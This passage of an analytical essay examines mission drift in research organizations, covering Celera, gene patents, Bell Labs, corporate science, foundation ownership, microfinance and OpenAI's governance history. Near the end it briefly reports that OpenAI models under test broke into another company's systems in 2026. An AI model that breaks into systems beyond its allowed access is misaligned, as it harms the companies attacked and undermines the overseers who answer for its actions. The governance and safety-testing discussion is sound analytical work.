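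Based on all the tests, Williams estimates the loss at 20% to 30%. Some of this may reflect a shift in research, since scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied others instead. The estimate also leaves out any benefits Celera brought. After the company was founded, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited Celera. The company may therefore have sped up work on the whole genome while slowing work on its own 6% of the genes.

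### Why gene patents had little effect

In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2015) found that patents on human genes, many of them held by biotechnology companies such as Genentech, had almost no effect on later research and product development. Patented genes attract more research than unpatented ones, but they did so before they were patented, so a simple comparison is misleading. Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, which had received similar attention before the companies applied. Afterwards, the two groups had similar rates of scientific papers, drug trials and diagnostic tests. The estimates generally rule out a change of more than 5% to 15% in either direction.

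"How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?" also estimated the effect of gene patents on later research by comparing applications assigned to lenient and strict patent examiners. Some examiners grant patents more readily than others, and the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within a specialist group and year. An examiner whose approval rate was ten percentage points higher than a colleague's was about nine points more likely to approve a given gene patent. The estimated effects were again small, though they are less precise and cannot always exclude a loss as large as the one from Celera's terms.

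The two findings are compatible because the two kinds of protection gave researchers different access to the data. A gene patent application had to disclose the exact sequence publicly, whether or not the patent office approved it, so researchers could see the sequences in both groups that Sampat and Williams compared. To see Celera's data, they had to accept its terms, and one scientist told Williams it was unclear whether those terms allowed sharing the data with graduate students. On this account, ownership did little harm as long as everyone could read the result.

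Sampat and Williams offer this as a plausible explanation but did not test it. Patent holders may also have licensed their genes readily, since very few gene patents ended in court. The findings may not extend to other inventions, because the patent office had unusually strict rules for disclosing gene sequences, and readers might learn much less from a vaguer patent.

Celera had applied for patents on its genes and mostly failed to get them, so it hired a lawyer to design the restrictive contract as the next best option. Denying patents can therefore push a company toward more secretive ways of owning its results. An organization that patents and publishes its results, as Genentech did, may hinder other researchers less than one that owns no patents but controls who sees its data.

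### DuPont's mice

Fiona Murray and colleagues found a loss of follow-on research similar to that in the Celera case when they studied laboratory mice. DuPont, the American chemical company, restricted how scientists could use certain genetically engineered mice that it controlled, until agreements with NIH eased access. Murray and colleagues compared citations to papers on these mice with citations to papers on mice that DuPont had never restricted. Williams reports that citations rose by 20% to 40% after the agreements.

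Aghion and Dewatripont, who worked on the study, had helped model when it is worthwhile to direct scientists. The results also suggested that the restrictions had made experiments less varied, as their model predicts. The study's most likely weakness is the choice of mice. NIH probably negotiated over the ones that scientists most wanted, and interest in those might have grown faster anyway. Two studies of biology, with different materials and different owners, found losses of about the same size, which is reassuring.

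### What the rules did to the organizations

Rules imposed from outside did open research, and other inventors sometimes gained a lot. But the rules could have been self-defeating if the organizations bound by them had responded by doing less research. AT&T offers the best evidence on this, because economists have tracked its patents after both 1956 and 1984.

After 1956 AT&T kept its research spending at about 0.5% of revenue. Because revenue was growing, the staff of Bell Labs rose from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. AT&T's patenting fell slightly behind that of other companies in the same fields. AT&T also built on its own freed patents about a third less than expected, but other companies' extra work on them more than made up for this.

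The 1956 consent decree changed what AT&T studied more than how much research it did. The company could no longer sell most products outside telecommunications, and a growing share of its patents concerned telephone equipment. This brought its research closer to its stated purpose, the opposite of mission drift, but also made it somewhat less varied.

The decree freed only patents already issued. From early 1955, when managers probably knew the outline of the settlement, AT&T's pending applications became less likely to be granted than other companies' applications from the same year. Watzinger and colleagues interpret this as deliberate delay by AT&T. A rule that opens only what exists on a certain date gives an organization a reason to hold results back until the date has passed.

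The effects of the 1984 break-up are harder to judge, because no other company resembled AT&T. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore compared it with a weighted mix of companies (49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric) whose combined patenting had followed AT&T's before 1982. AT&T and its successor companies filed 107 fewer patents a year than this mix, a drop equal to 24% of AT&T's earlier average. But they produced about 16 more patents a year that ranked among the most-cited tenth in their field, compared with a different mix of companies.

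Watzinger and Schnitzer suggest that a monopolist has little reason to develop products that would replace its own. AT&T faced no competition and published a good deal of science, but when Clarence Hickman of Bell Labs invented an answering machine in 1934, the company's managers kept the machine secret because they feared that customers would make fewer calls if someone could record them.

The finding about top patents is weaker than it looks. The government dropped its own antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement, so IBM's patenting may have changed for reasons unrelated to AT&T. Patent citations also miss most basic physics, and the figures end in 1990, just before Bell Labs made its largest cuts to physical science. They therefore cannot disprove Anthony Tyson's view that the laboratory had been declining since the break-up.

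AT&T could also absorb the 1956 decree more easily than most companies. Telephone customers paid for its research, so losing royalties gave it little reason to cut it back. Celera had no such protection. It stopped sequencing in 2001, the public project released the rest of its genes over the next two years, and the company turned to making gene-based medical products. Competition from free data probably sped up that change, although Celera had always planned to do some research of its own.

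## Surveys and statistics across many organizations

Historians and economists studied AT&T, Xerox and Celera because unusual things happened to them. Surveys of scientists and records of thousands of companies can help show whether other organizations behave the same way. These sources cover ordinary laboratories as well as famous ones, but they contain much less detail about each, and few of the researchers who compiled them were looking for mission drift.

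### How often scientists withhold results

In a 1997 survey by David Blumenthal of Harvard and his colleagues, about a fifth of 2,167 American life scientists said they had delayed publishing a result for more than six months in the previous three years. Scientists commercializing their research were more likely to report such a delay.

Contracts with companies often allow publication delays. Campbell and Bendavid (2003), in *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in Genetics and the Life Sciences*, cite a survey of life science companies that paid for university research. More than 80% said their agreements sometimes required scientists to keep results secret until after a patent filing. NIH reviewed a set of agreements and found that a fifth let the company delay publication for more than six months.

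Scientists also refuse to share data and materials after they publish. Eric Campbell and his colleagues surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 universities with the most NIH funding, according to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). Of the geneticists who had asked colleagues for something related to published work, 47% had been refused at least once in three years.

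That figure makes refusal sound more common than it was, because colleagues turned down only about 10% of all requests. If each request has a 10% chance of refusal, a scientist who makes six requests has a 47% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.9⁶). Still, 28% of geneticists said refusals had left them unable to confirm published research.

Only 12% of the geneticists admitted to refusing anyone, perhaps because a few scientists with popular materials receive most of the requests, or because people remember other people's refusals better than their own. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* found a similar gap among 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows, of whom about 23% had been refused a request about published work and 7.9% had refused someone else.

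Most refusals seem to have had little to do with money. Of the geneticists who admitted withholding something they had published about, 80% said it took too much effort to provide, 64% wanted to protect a junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% wanted to protect their own. These motives are all much older than biotechnology companies. Scientists who patented their work or started companies were more likely to refuse requests and to delay publication, but they may also have had more valuable results that more people would ask for.

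A single survey also can't establish that sharing declined, because scientists may have refused one request in ten in 1970 as well. The norm of sharing still had support in 2001, when Campbell and Bendavid surveyed the officials who manage patents and licences at the same 100 universities. Of the 79 who replied, all but one or two agreed that academics should share freely with one another after publication, but only 30.5% thought they should do so before publication.

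### What secrecy costs an employer

If scientists value publishing, a laboratory that closes its research should have to pay them more. Stern (1999) tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* by comparing the different job offers that the same person had received. Comparing salaries between open and closed companies would not measure the effect, because stronger scientists get better offers of every kind and companies that allow publishing tend to hire them. The 66 biologists in the sample had received 166 offers, 123 of them with usable salary data, and the average salary was a little over $60,000.

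Stern found that, among job offers made to the same biologist, those that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less, or roughly $15,000 on an average offer. He found no clear difference in pay when he did not account for who received each offer.

The estimate is shaky because more than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so it depends on about a dozen that did not. It also shrank, and became only marginally significant, when Stern left out jobs at universities. Stern's related finding that employers paid less when they rewarded publication more strongly was more robust, and held among non-academic employers too. The abstract of the published 2004 version still reports that scientists accept lower pay in exchange for openness but gives no percentage.

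An average also hides how much scientists differ in the value they place on publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industry would give it up for no extra pay. Sauermann and Roach's earlier study, *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need in jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. The abler scientists wanted more money to give up publishing because they cared more about it.

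Suppose a laboratory with 200 scientists earning $60,000 each decides to stop publishing and has to raise their salaries by a quarter. The raises would cost $3 million a year, which is 15% of a $20 million budget but less than 1% of the revenue from a product that brings in $500 million. A breakout product therefore makes secrecy affordable as well as tempting. The greater loss would be the scientists whom no reasonable raise could keep, who would probably include some of the best. This supports the view that Genentech let its scientists publish partly to recruit them.

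### Academics who take out patents

*The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2006) examined the careers of 3,862 academic life scientists between 1967 and 1999. The 717 who held patents published about one and a half times as many papers as the others at every career stage. Critics of university patenting had feared that professors would publish less once they could profit from their discoveries.

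Productive scientists are more likely to patent, so Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of patenting from his or her earlier record. They then gave extra weight to scientists whose choice was unlikely given that record, such as a scientist with a modest record who patented or a star who did not, so that patenting and non-patenting scientists had similar histories. Scientists who had started patenting published 52% more than the others without this weighting and 29% more with it. The average quality of their papers did not fall, and in the version published in 2009 it improved slightly.

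Patenting scientists' topics changed a little. Azoulay and colleagues scored papers by how often their title words appeared in the work of scientists who patented, and this score rose by 5.3% after a scientist's first patent application. These scientists also wrote more papers with company researchers and published more often in journals that company researchers used.

The weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the record. A scientist who has just made an important discovery looks like any other until the papers come out. Scientists were more likely to apply for a patent the year after an unusually productive year, which suggests that papers and patents often came from the same discovery. Some of the 29% may therefore reflect having something worth patenting, rather than the effect of patenting it. Scientists who applied for a patent were also 36% more likely to leave academia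 the following year. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for departures, but departures can make a university less open even if everyone who stays keeps publishing.

These results can be reconciled with the surveys because counts of papers don't capture delays in publishing or refusals to share materials. A scientist could publish more papers than anyone else in the department while holding each one back for seven months and refusing to send out cells. Williams's study of Celera and Murray's study of DuPont's mice suggest that such delays and refusals can slow other people's research considerably.

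### Companies retreat from science

Company laboratories published less between 1980 and 2006. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, matched more than 4,000 listed American companies to the 452,297 scientific articles their employees wrote or co-wrote in that period. Some of the decline came from new companies that had never published much. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut their output by about 25% a decade, and by about 35% in leading journals. Their output in minor journals hardly changed. Patenting by the companies in the sample roughly doubled on average.

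IBM published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006. In 1989 it began requiring scientists to earn between a quarter and half of their performance points through patents. Ralph Gomory, a former research director at IBM, told Arora and his colleagues that the company had played down the scanning tunnelling microscope, which won its inventors a Nobel prize, because it feared its share price would fall.

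Arora and colleagues tested several explanations by working out how investors and corporate buyers would price a company's scientific ability if each explanation were true. The researchers measured that ability by the company's past papers.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Research became more expensive | Existing scientific ability should become more valuable, because it is harder to replace | Its value to investors fell by about two-thirds in a decade at established research companies |
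| Companies did as much research but kept it secret | Buyers should still pay extra for companies with scientific ability | The extra amount fell almost to zero |
| Inventions relied less on science | Patents should cite fewer papers, or older ones | Patents cited more papers, of about the same age |
| Companies gained less from doing research themselves | Companies should publish less, and their scientific ability should lose value | Both happened |

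They favour the last explanation, that companies still needed science but could increasingly get it from universities and start-ups. In a survey of more than 6,000 American companies, 49% of those that had innovated between 2007 and 2009 said their most important new product had come from outside the company.

The case against secrecy is the weakest part of this argument. If companies began to hide their best work, papers would become a poorer guide to scientific ability, and buyers might stop paying for papers while still paying for the ability. The estimates also depend on a small part of the sample, since only 836 of the 26,884 acquired companies had published anything by the time they were sold.

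Spending figures provide a check that does not depend on papers. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) reports that research fell from about 30% of American companies' R&D spending in 1985 to under 20% in 2015, as development took a larger share. But the amount companies spent on research grew slightly between 1990 and 2010, so they may also have published less of what they found.

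The reason research became less profitable for companies is also unsettled. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, linked the decline to globalization and to companies' narrower range of businesses. The 2018 version discusses these causes and investors' impatience but does not test them. Drug companies were an exception because their total number of papers rose, though they too published less in leading journals. Drugs are unusually easy to protect with patents, which may be why publishing still did these companies little harm.

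### Companies owned by foundations

If impatient investors are part of the problem, a company with a very patient owner should behave differently. Industrial foundations, such as those that control Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk, are the most patient owners that researchers have studied in significant numbers. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared companies owned by Danish foundations with companies that had other kinds of owners.

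The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Thomsen and colleagues credit the foundations' charters and the absence of heirs or investors who could cash in.

The stability of ownership is unsurprising, since the charters more or less require it. The other results are more informative, but they may reflect selection, because founders choose which companies to give away and may choose ones that were already stable.

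An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 companies, 50 of them sturdy, with a 90% chance of surviving for twenty years, and 50 fragile, with a 50% chance. The founders of 20 sturdy companies leave them to foundations, which have no effect on survival. After twenty years, 18 of those 20 companies (90%) survive, compared with 52 of the other 80 (27 sturdy and 25 fragile), or 65%. Foundation ownership appears to raise survival by 25 percentage points, but the whole difference arises because only founders of sturdy companies chose it.

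Selection may be weaker in practice. Thomsen and colleagues note that some founders use a foundation because they have no children able or willing to take over, which may be unrelated to the company's strength. Comparing the same companies before and after the transfer would help, because a company that was always stable would look stable in both periods. But it would not fully rule out selection, since a founder might wait for a good moment to hand over.

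Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that Copenhagen Business School and nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, had paid for the study. They said the grant agreement guaranteed their scientific freedom and that nobody had interfered, and there is no evidence that anyone did. But the original article had left out the funding information, which readers would have wanted because the article recommends foundations to policymakers. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) records a further grant to Thomsen of about a million Danish kroner for research on the same subject.

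Even if foundations do cause companies to take a longer view, that doesn't show that they make companies more open or cautious. Long-term owners may be more willing to delay a product for safety, since they will still own the company when the harm appears, but none of the measures above capture this. The results also don't carry over to public benefit corporations, whose stockholders can sell at any time and profit personally from a higher share price. Those stockholders lack the features that Thomsen and colleagues think make foundations patient.

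### Measuring drift directly: microfinance

Economists have measured mission drift across hundreds of microfinance lenders, mainly by checking whether their average loans grew. In *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) used eleven years of data on 379 lenders in 74 countries (sample size as reported by MicroCapital). They also looked at whether lenders were shifting from groups to individuals, from rural to urban customers, and away from women.

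They found no general drift. Average loans had not grown across the industry, and lenders had not shifted toward lending to individuals or in towns. But when a lender's average profit or costs rose, its average loan tended to rise too. The result on profit is some of the most direct evidence that profit pulls organizations away from a mission. The result on costs suggests that expensive operations also pull them away, presumably because one large loan is cheaper to manage than ten small ones. An earlier study of 124 lenders in 49 countries, by Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch (2007), found that lenders could make a profit while serving the poor, but that there was a trade-off between profit and reaching the very poorest.

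An average for the whole industry can hide differences between lenders that drifted and lenders that shifted toward poorer customers. Average loan size can also mislead for a single lender. If a lender with 100 loans of $150 to poor customers adds 20 loans of $1,000 to shopkeepers and uses the profit to keep the small loans cheap, its average loan rises from $150 to about $292, although it serves as many poor people as before. Measuring a laboratory's openness by papers per employee would mislead in the same way if the laboratory hired a large sales force.

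A microfinance lender sells the service its mission calls for, while a research laboratory may sell something quite separate from the knowledge it promised to share. The finding about profit is therefore a reason to look for the same pattern in laboratories, but it is not evidence that the pattern exists there.

### Were the famous cases typical?

Bell Labs looks more ordinary beside these figures, because its cuts to physical science in the early 1990s came around the time IBM's publications peaked. This timing weakens the idea that the break-up of AT&T explains most of the decline. Genentech's openness was less unusual than it seemed in the 1970s, because by the late 1990s most research jobs for biologists allowed publishing.

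Statistics across many companies give little support to the idea that commercial success makes a laboratory less open. Arora and colleagues describe companies leaving science because research had become less profitable, which is nearly the opposite of a company abandoning its ideals after becoming rich. But they did not separate companies with a breakout product from the rest, so their averages could easily hide a smaller group that became less open for that reason. Researchers could use the same data to answer the question by identifying companies where one product came to supply most of the revenue and comparing their papers before and after.

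These statistics include almost nothing about safety norms. The UCSF group that used an uncertified plasmid in 1977 published promptly in *Science* and applied for a patent, so it would count as a productive and open laboratory in data like those of Azoulay and colleagues. The statistics also omit whether an organization's commitments were ever seriously tested. A database records that a company stayed with its foundation for forty years, but not whether anyone ever made the foundation a tempting offer.

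The company figures provide a baseline for judging other laboratories. Between 1980 and 2006, published research at companies with established research fell by an average of 25% a decade, or a little under 3% a year. A decline at that pace in another laboratory would match this long-running corporate trend, but the trend can't explain a laboratory's output halving in two years.

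## OpenAI: founding promises, tax filings and the court record

OpenAI's promises are easy to date because the laboratory published its principles, filed annual tax forms as a charity, and fought a lawsuit in which both sides released private emails and senior people testified under penalty of perjury. These records also preserve exact wording, which people tend to misremember.

OpenAI wrote its tax forms for the Internal Revenue Service, its 2019 announcement for investors and recruits, and its 2025 agreement with California for an attorney general who could have challenged the deal. Lawyers chose which emails to release, and witnesses answered only what lawyers asked. The record is therefore good evidence of OpenAI's commitments but weaker evidence of its reasons for making them.

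The December 2015 founding statement on OpenAI's site now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), written for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity, copied the press release on the day it came out. In that copy, the phrase ends "as is possible safely". Either OpenAI edited its page later or it issued two versions.

### The promises of 2015 to 2019

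In its founding statement, OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and aimed to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. The statement's language on publishing was soft. An early version of OpenAI's website, kept by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a firmer commitment to "not keep information private for private benefit", though OpenAI expected to eventually create formal processes for withholding technology on safety grounds. This is the clearest version of its openness norm because it allows only safety as a reason for secrecy.

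The founders' private emails were less idealistic. In May 2015 Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk a project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and whose staff would get "startup-like compensation", as Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* records. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the founding, the research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on the dangers of open AI. The concern was that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, open code would help unscrupulous developers with the most hardware. Sutskever concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the laboratory got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup".

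OpenAI (2024) published that exchange to show that Musk had agreed. In the main text, OpenAI cut Sutskever's sentence short, omitting an aside, printed by VentureBeat, that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Openness was partly a way to hire people from the start, as publishing was for Genentech. It could still have been sincere, but a norm that exists to attract recruits loses much of its purpose once a famous product attracts them.

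Funding became a problem for OpenAI in 2017. The founders had announced $1 billion in commitments, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. In an early progress report to Musk, OpenAI had rated big computing clusters as less important than good ideas, but by the end of 2017 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars a year. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed that this required a for-profit company, asked for a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive, then suggested attaching the laboratory to Tesla. Musk left in February 2018.

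OpenAI issued its Charter that year. Its mission was now to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and made the unusual promise that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. It also expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

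OpenAI created its for-profit company in March 2019. The company limited what investors and staff could earn, to 100 times the investment in the first round, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Contracts opened with a warning that the duty to the Charter came before anyone's financial stake. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI then had about 100 employees and was working on new technologies, "not commercial products". It hoped to create safe AGI first and then work out how to earn a return. By June 2020 it was selling access to a language model.

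### What closed before ChatGPT, and what closed after

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing misuse, then releases it in November |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| June 2020 | OpenAI sells access to GPT-3 and keeps the model, but has published a long paper on how it works |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT launches |
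| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or training method |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes the weights of two language models |

ChatGPT cannot have caused OpenAI to become less open in 2019 and 2020, because it was not released until 2022. Sutskever had argued for secrecy three years before the first of those changes. GPT-3 came after Microsoft's investment, so a need for investors' money could explain why OpenAI sold that model instead of giving it away. The sharpest reduction in openness came less than four months after ChatGPT's release. In 2026 OpenAI described its history as a research phase followed by one in which "we became a product company".

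### Did safety require the secrecy?

OpenAI's best defence is that it gave up openness for safety. Its founders discussed the danger before they had anything to sell, and OpenAI said in its Charter, two years before its first commercial product, that it expected to publish less. It also held back GPT-2 when it had no customers, and released it after the misuse it feared did not appear on a large scale.

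The safety case for withholding details is weaker for GPT-4. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, and Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was the more pressing reason. Knowing the model's size would help a rival laboratory much more than a criminal without a data centre. By the standard on its early website, OpenAI was keeping information private for private benefit.

OpenAI could answer that its lead is a safety measure. It argued in its Charter that a laboratory has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. But this reasoning would justify hiding anything a competitor might want, so it removes the limit that the early website had set.

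A laboratory that withholds research for safety reasons should at least be willing to show it to outside safety researchers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) had begun on-site evaluations of its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring. It also set rules for settling disputes and publishing results. This is a real concession, although it came more than three years after GPT-4.

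### The board, the safety teams and the computing pledge

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, delivered the news, according to Mollman (2023). The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, relays a later Wall Street Journal report that executives had gathered dozens of examples of Altman's alleged lies. One alleged lie was that the legal department had approved a release without safety testing.

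Altman returned within five days, after staff threatened to leave. Nonprofit control failed its most serious test, even though no court or investor had taken away the board's legal power. The 2019 rules dealt with directors who owned stakes, but the pressure came from employees' shares and Microsoft's computers, the mechanism that the *Harvard Law Review* chapter called amoral drift. The episode is a weaker test of the safety norm, since the board's stated complaint was about honesty.

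In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

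Because the pledge ran for four years, OpenAI could fall far behind in the first year without formally breaking it, and no outsider had a right to inspect the records. Still, of all the promises OpenAI broke or bent, this is the one its product most plausibly undermined, because customers and safety researchers use the same chips and each new subscriber made the pledge harder to keep.

More people left in 2024, including John Schulman, a co-founder, and Lilian Weng, who led safety systems. Miles Brundage also left, and OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he had advised. Some people who left earlier had already founded Anthropic. By April 2025, the press had reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it spent on safety testing. Departures are ambiguous evidence of mission drift, because people also leave successful companies for money or better jobs, but several of these people gave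 safety as a reason.

OpenAI also made its written safety rules more flexible. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute described the clause to Fortune (2025) as part of a race to the bottom. OpenAI said that it would first check that the risk had changed and would announce any adjustment.

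California can enforce a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI-safety advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, compared it with the voluntary version. The enforceable document lacks the rule that development must stop when a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability, and under it OpenAI "may" consult outside testers. Ordinary legal caution could explain these differences, since any company promises less when a court might hold it to its words, but they do suggest that the voluntary version deserves limited weight.

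### The restructuring of October 2025

Investors pressed for a new structure. According to Obsolete, those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back with interest unless OpenAI converted within two years. Half of a later $40 billion round reportedly depended on conversion by the end of 2025. OpenAI's first plan would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder that made grants. In May 2025, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining the plan, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

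The restructured company, OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation. When the restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit, held about 26% of the company and Microsoft held about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. Not For Private Gain calculates that the Foundation's share would have fallen to about 22% if the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 was all new stock. The Foundation's Class N shares still let it choose the company's directors, although it is not the only body that can remove them.

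The new structure removed the cap on investors' returns, which let them receive money that would previously have gone to the nonprofit. For example, if the old rules had limited investors and staff to a combined $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received everything above that. This figure is invented, and the real contracts were more complicated.

| Value OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
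|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, the nonprofit will have done well from the exchange and will have had assets to spend years earlier. The nonprofit loses heavily if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it forecast in 2019, when it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe investors and staff. Ebrahim compares OpenAI with Health Net, a Californian health insurer that converted to a for-profit in 1992, when regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation.

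The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. Even Not For Private Gain, which considers the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission, called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan. These are the conditions that bear most on safety and control:

| Condition | What outsiders knew by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' money | The rule is in the company's charter; nobody outside can see how directors apply it |
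| The Foundation's safety committee can require changes or halt a release | Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified to two formal requests for delay |
| The company must give the Foundation staff and resources | The agreement is secret, and the Foundation had no known staff for oversight |
| The Foundation must approve any change of mission or sale of major assets in writing | No known occasion |
| The attorneys general get 21 days' notice before a change of control or mission | No known occasion |
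| The company must report publicly each year on its mission | OpenAI had not yet published the first report, due that autumn |

The first condition goes well beyond the balancing that Delaware law ordinarily requires, and two state officials can enforce it without owning stock.

The people applying the conditions are not fully independent of the company. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors in September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and the two who had joined in July run companies that are OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so the remark may be narrower than it sounds, but the description leaves out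 that a committee of the nonprofit can stop a product launch.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee has some effect. Besides the two formal requests, its questions had delayed other models, and Kolter recalled no pushback. Under the hypothetical odds in the first section, two successes would make it very likely that the safeguard is strong. But that calculation assumes that each success required a significant sacrifice from the company. Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted, and a committee with no real power could probably get a busy management to agree to a three-day delay.

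In a later case, managers stopped work themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into another company's systems. On 18 August it said it had paused many training and evaluation jobs because its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and by 10 September it was advertising a financial service built on Astra. OpenAI deserves credit for accepting the delay, but under its own framework it should have written the safeguards for critical models before it had one.

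### Nine tax filings

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) lists the mission from each of OpenAI's first nine tax forms. The list contains six wordings, so the statement changed five times, not six.

| Year the filing covers | Mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help build safe AI; "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
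| 2018–19 | Apparently the same without the promise to share openly |
| 2020 | Minor rewording; the promise to share is certainly gone |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity; "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–23 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity", still unconstrained by financial return |
| 2024 | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

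Press coverage concentrated on the removal of "safely" from the mission statement. Gioino writes that the word had been in every earlier filing, but it appears only in those for 2022 and 2023. Filings before 2022 mentioned "safe AI technology". OpenAI had already used the 2024 wording in its Charter six years earlier. When it announced the restructuring, OpenAI wrote that the words had changed to serve the same goal. Ebrahim regards the change as a sign that profit now outranks safety, but a shortened sentence is too little evidence for that. The better argument is that, in practice, directors are harder to hold to a duty that their mission does not mention.

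The other deletions are more informative. The promise of openness was gone from the filings by 2020, before OpenAI had a breakout product. The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" stayed until the filing for 2023, four years after OpenAI had taken on investors who expected a return. In both cases the wording and the conduct diverged. For the financial promise, the wording changed after the conduct, and that order distinguishes drift from an announced revision.

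Ebrahim also cites a report by Platformer, a technology newsletter, that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team by early 2026. This is weak evidence of mission drift by itself, since a reorganization can move people to other teams without ending their work, but it was the third such team to be disbanded in two years. OpenAI still publishes the Charter, as the attorneys general require. A news report reposted on index.vn compared the Charter with principles that OpenAI issued in April 2026 and found that suggestions for the whole industry had replaced many of the passages that began "we commit".

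### Musk's lawsuit and the former employees

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). He claimed he had given about $44 million on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He was awkwardly placed to make this claim because he had agreed to less openness in 2016, sought majority ownership in 2017 and later started a competing AI company.

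OpenAI replied that revenue serves the mission. Altman has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which would have used up most of the roughly $135 million that donors gave in total. OpenAI also points to the free version of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use, and to projects such as one offering cheaper farming advice in Kenya. On this account, OpenAI kept its purpose while changing how it pursued it, like the microfinance lenders that took investors' money and still served the poor.

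The argument explains why OpenAI needed investors, but it less easily explains why OpenAI removed the cap, since Microsoft had committed about $13 billion while the cap was in force. OpenAI can say that the next investors refused those terms, and the conversion deadlines support this. But OpenAI would then in effect be conceding that its funders changed its structure, an outcome Pfeffer and Salancik would have predicted.

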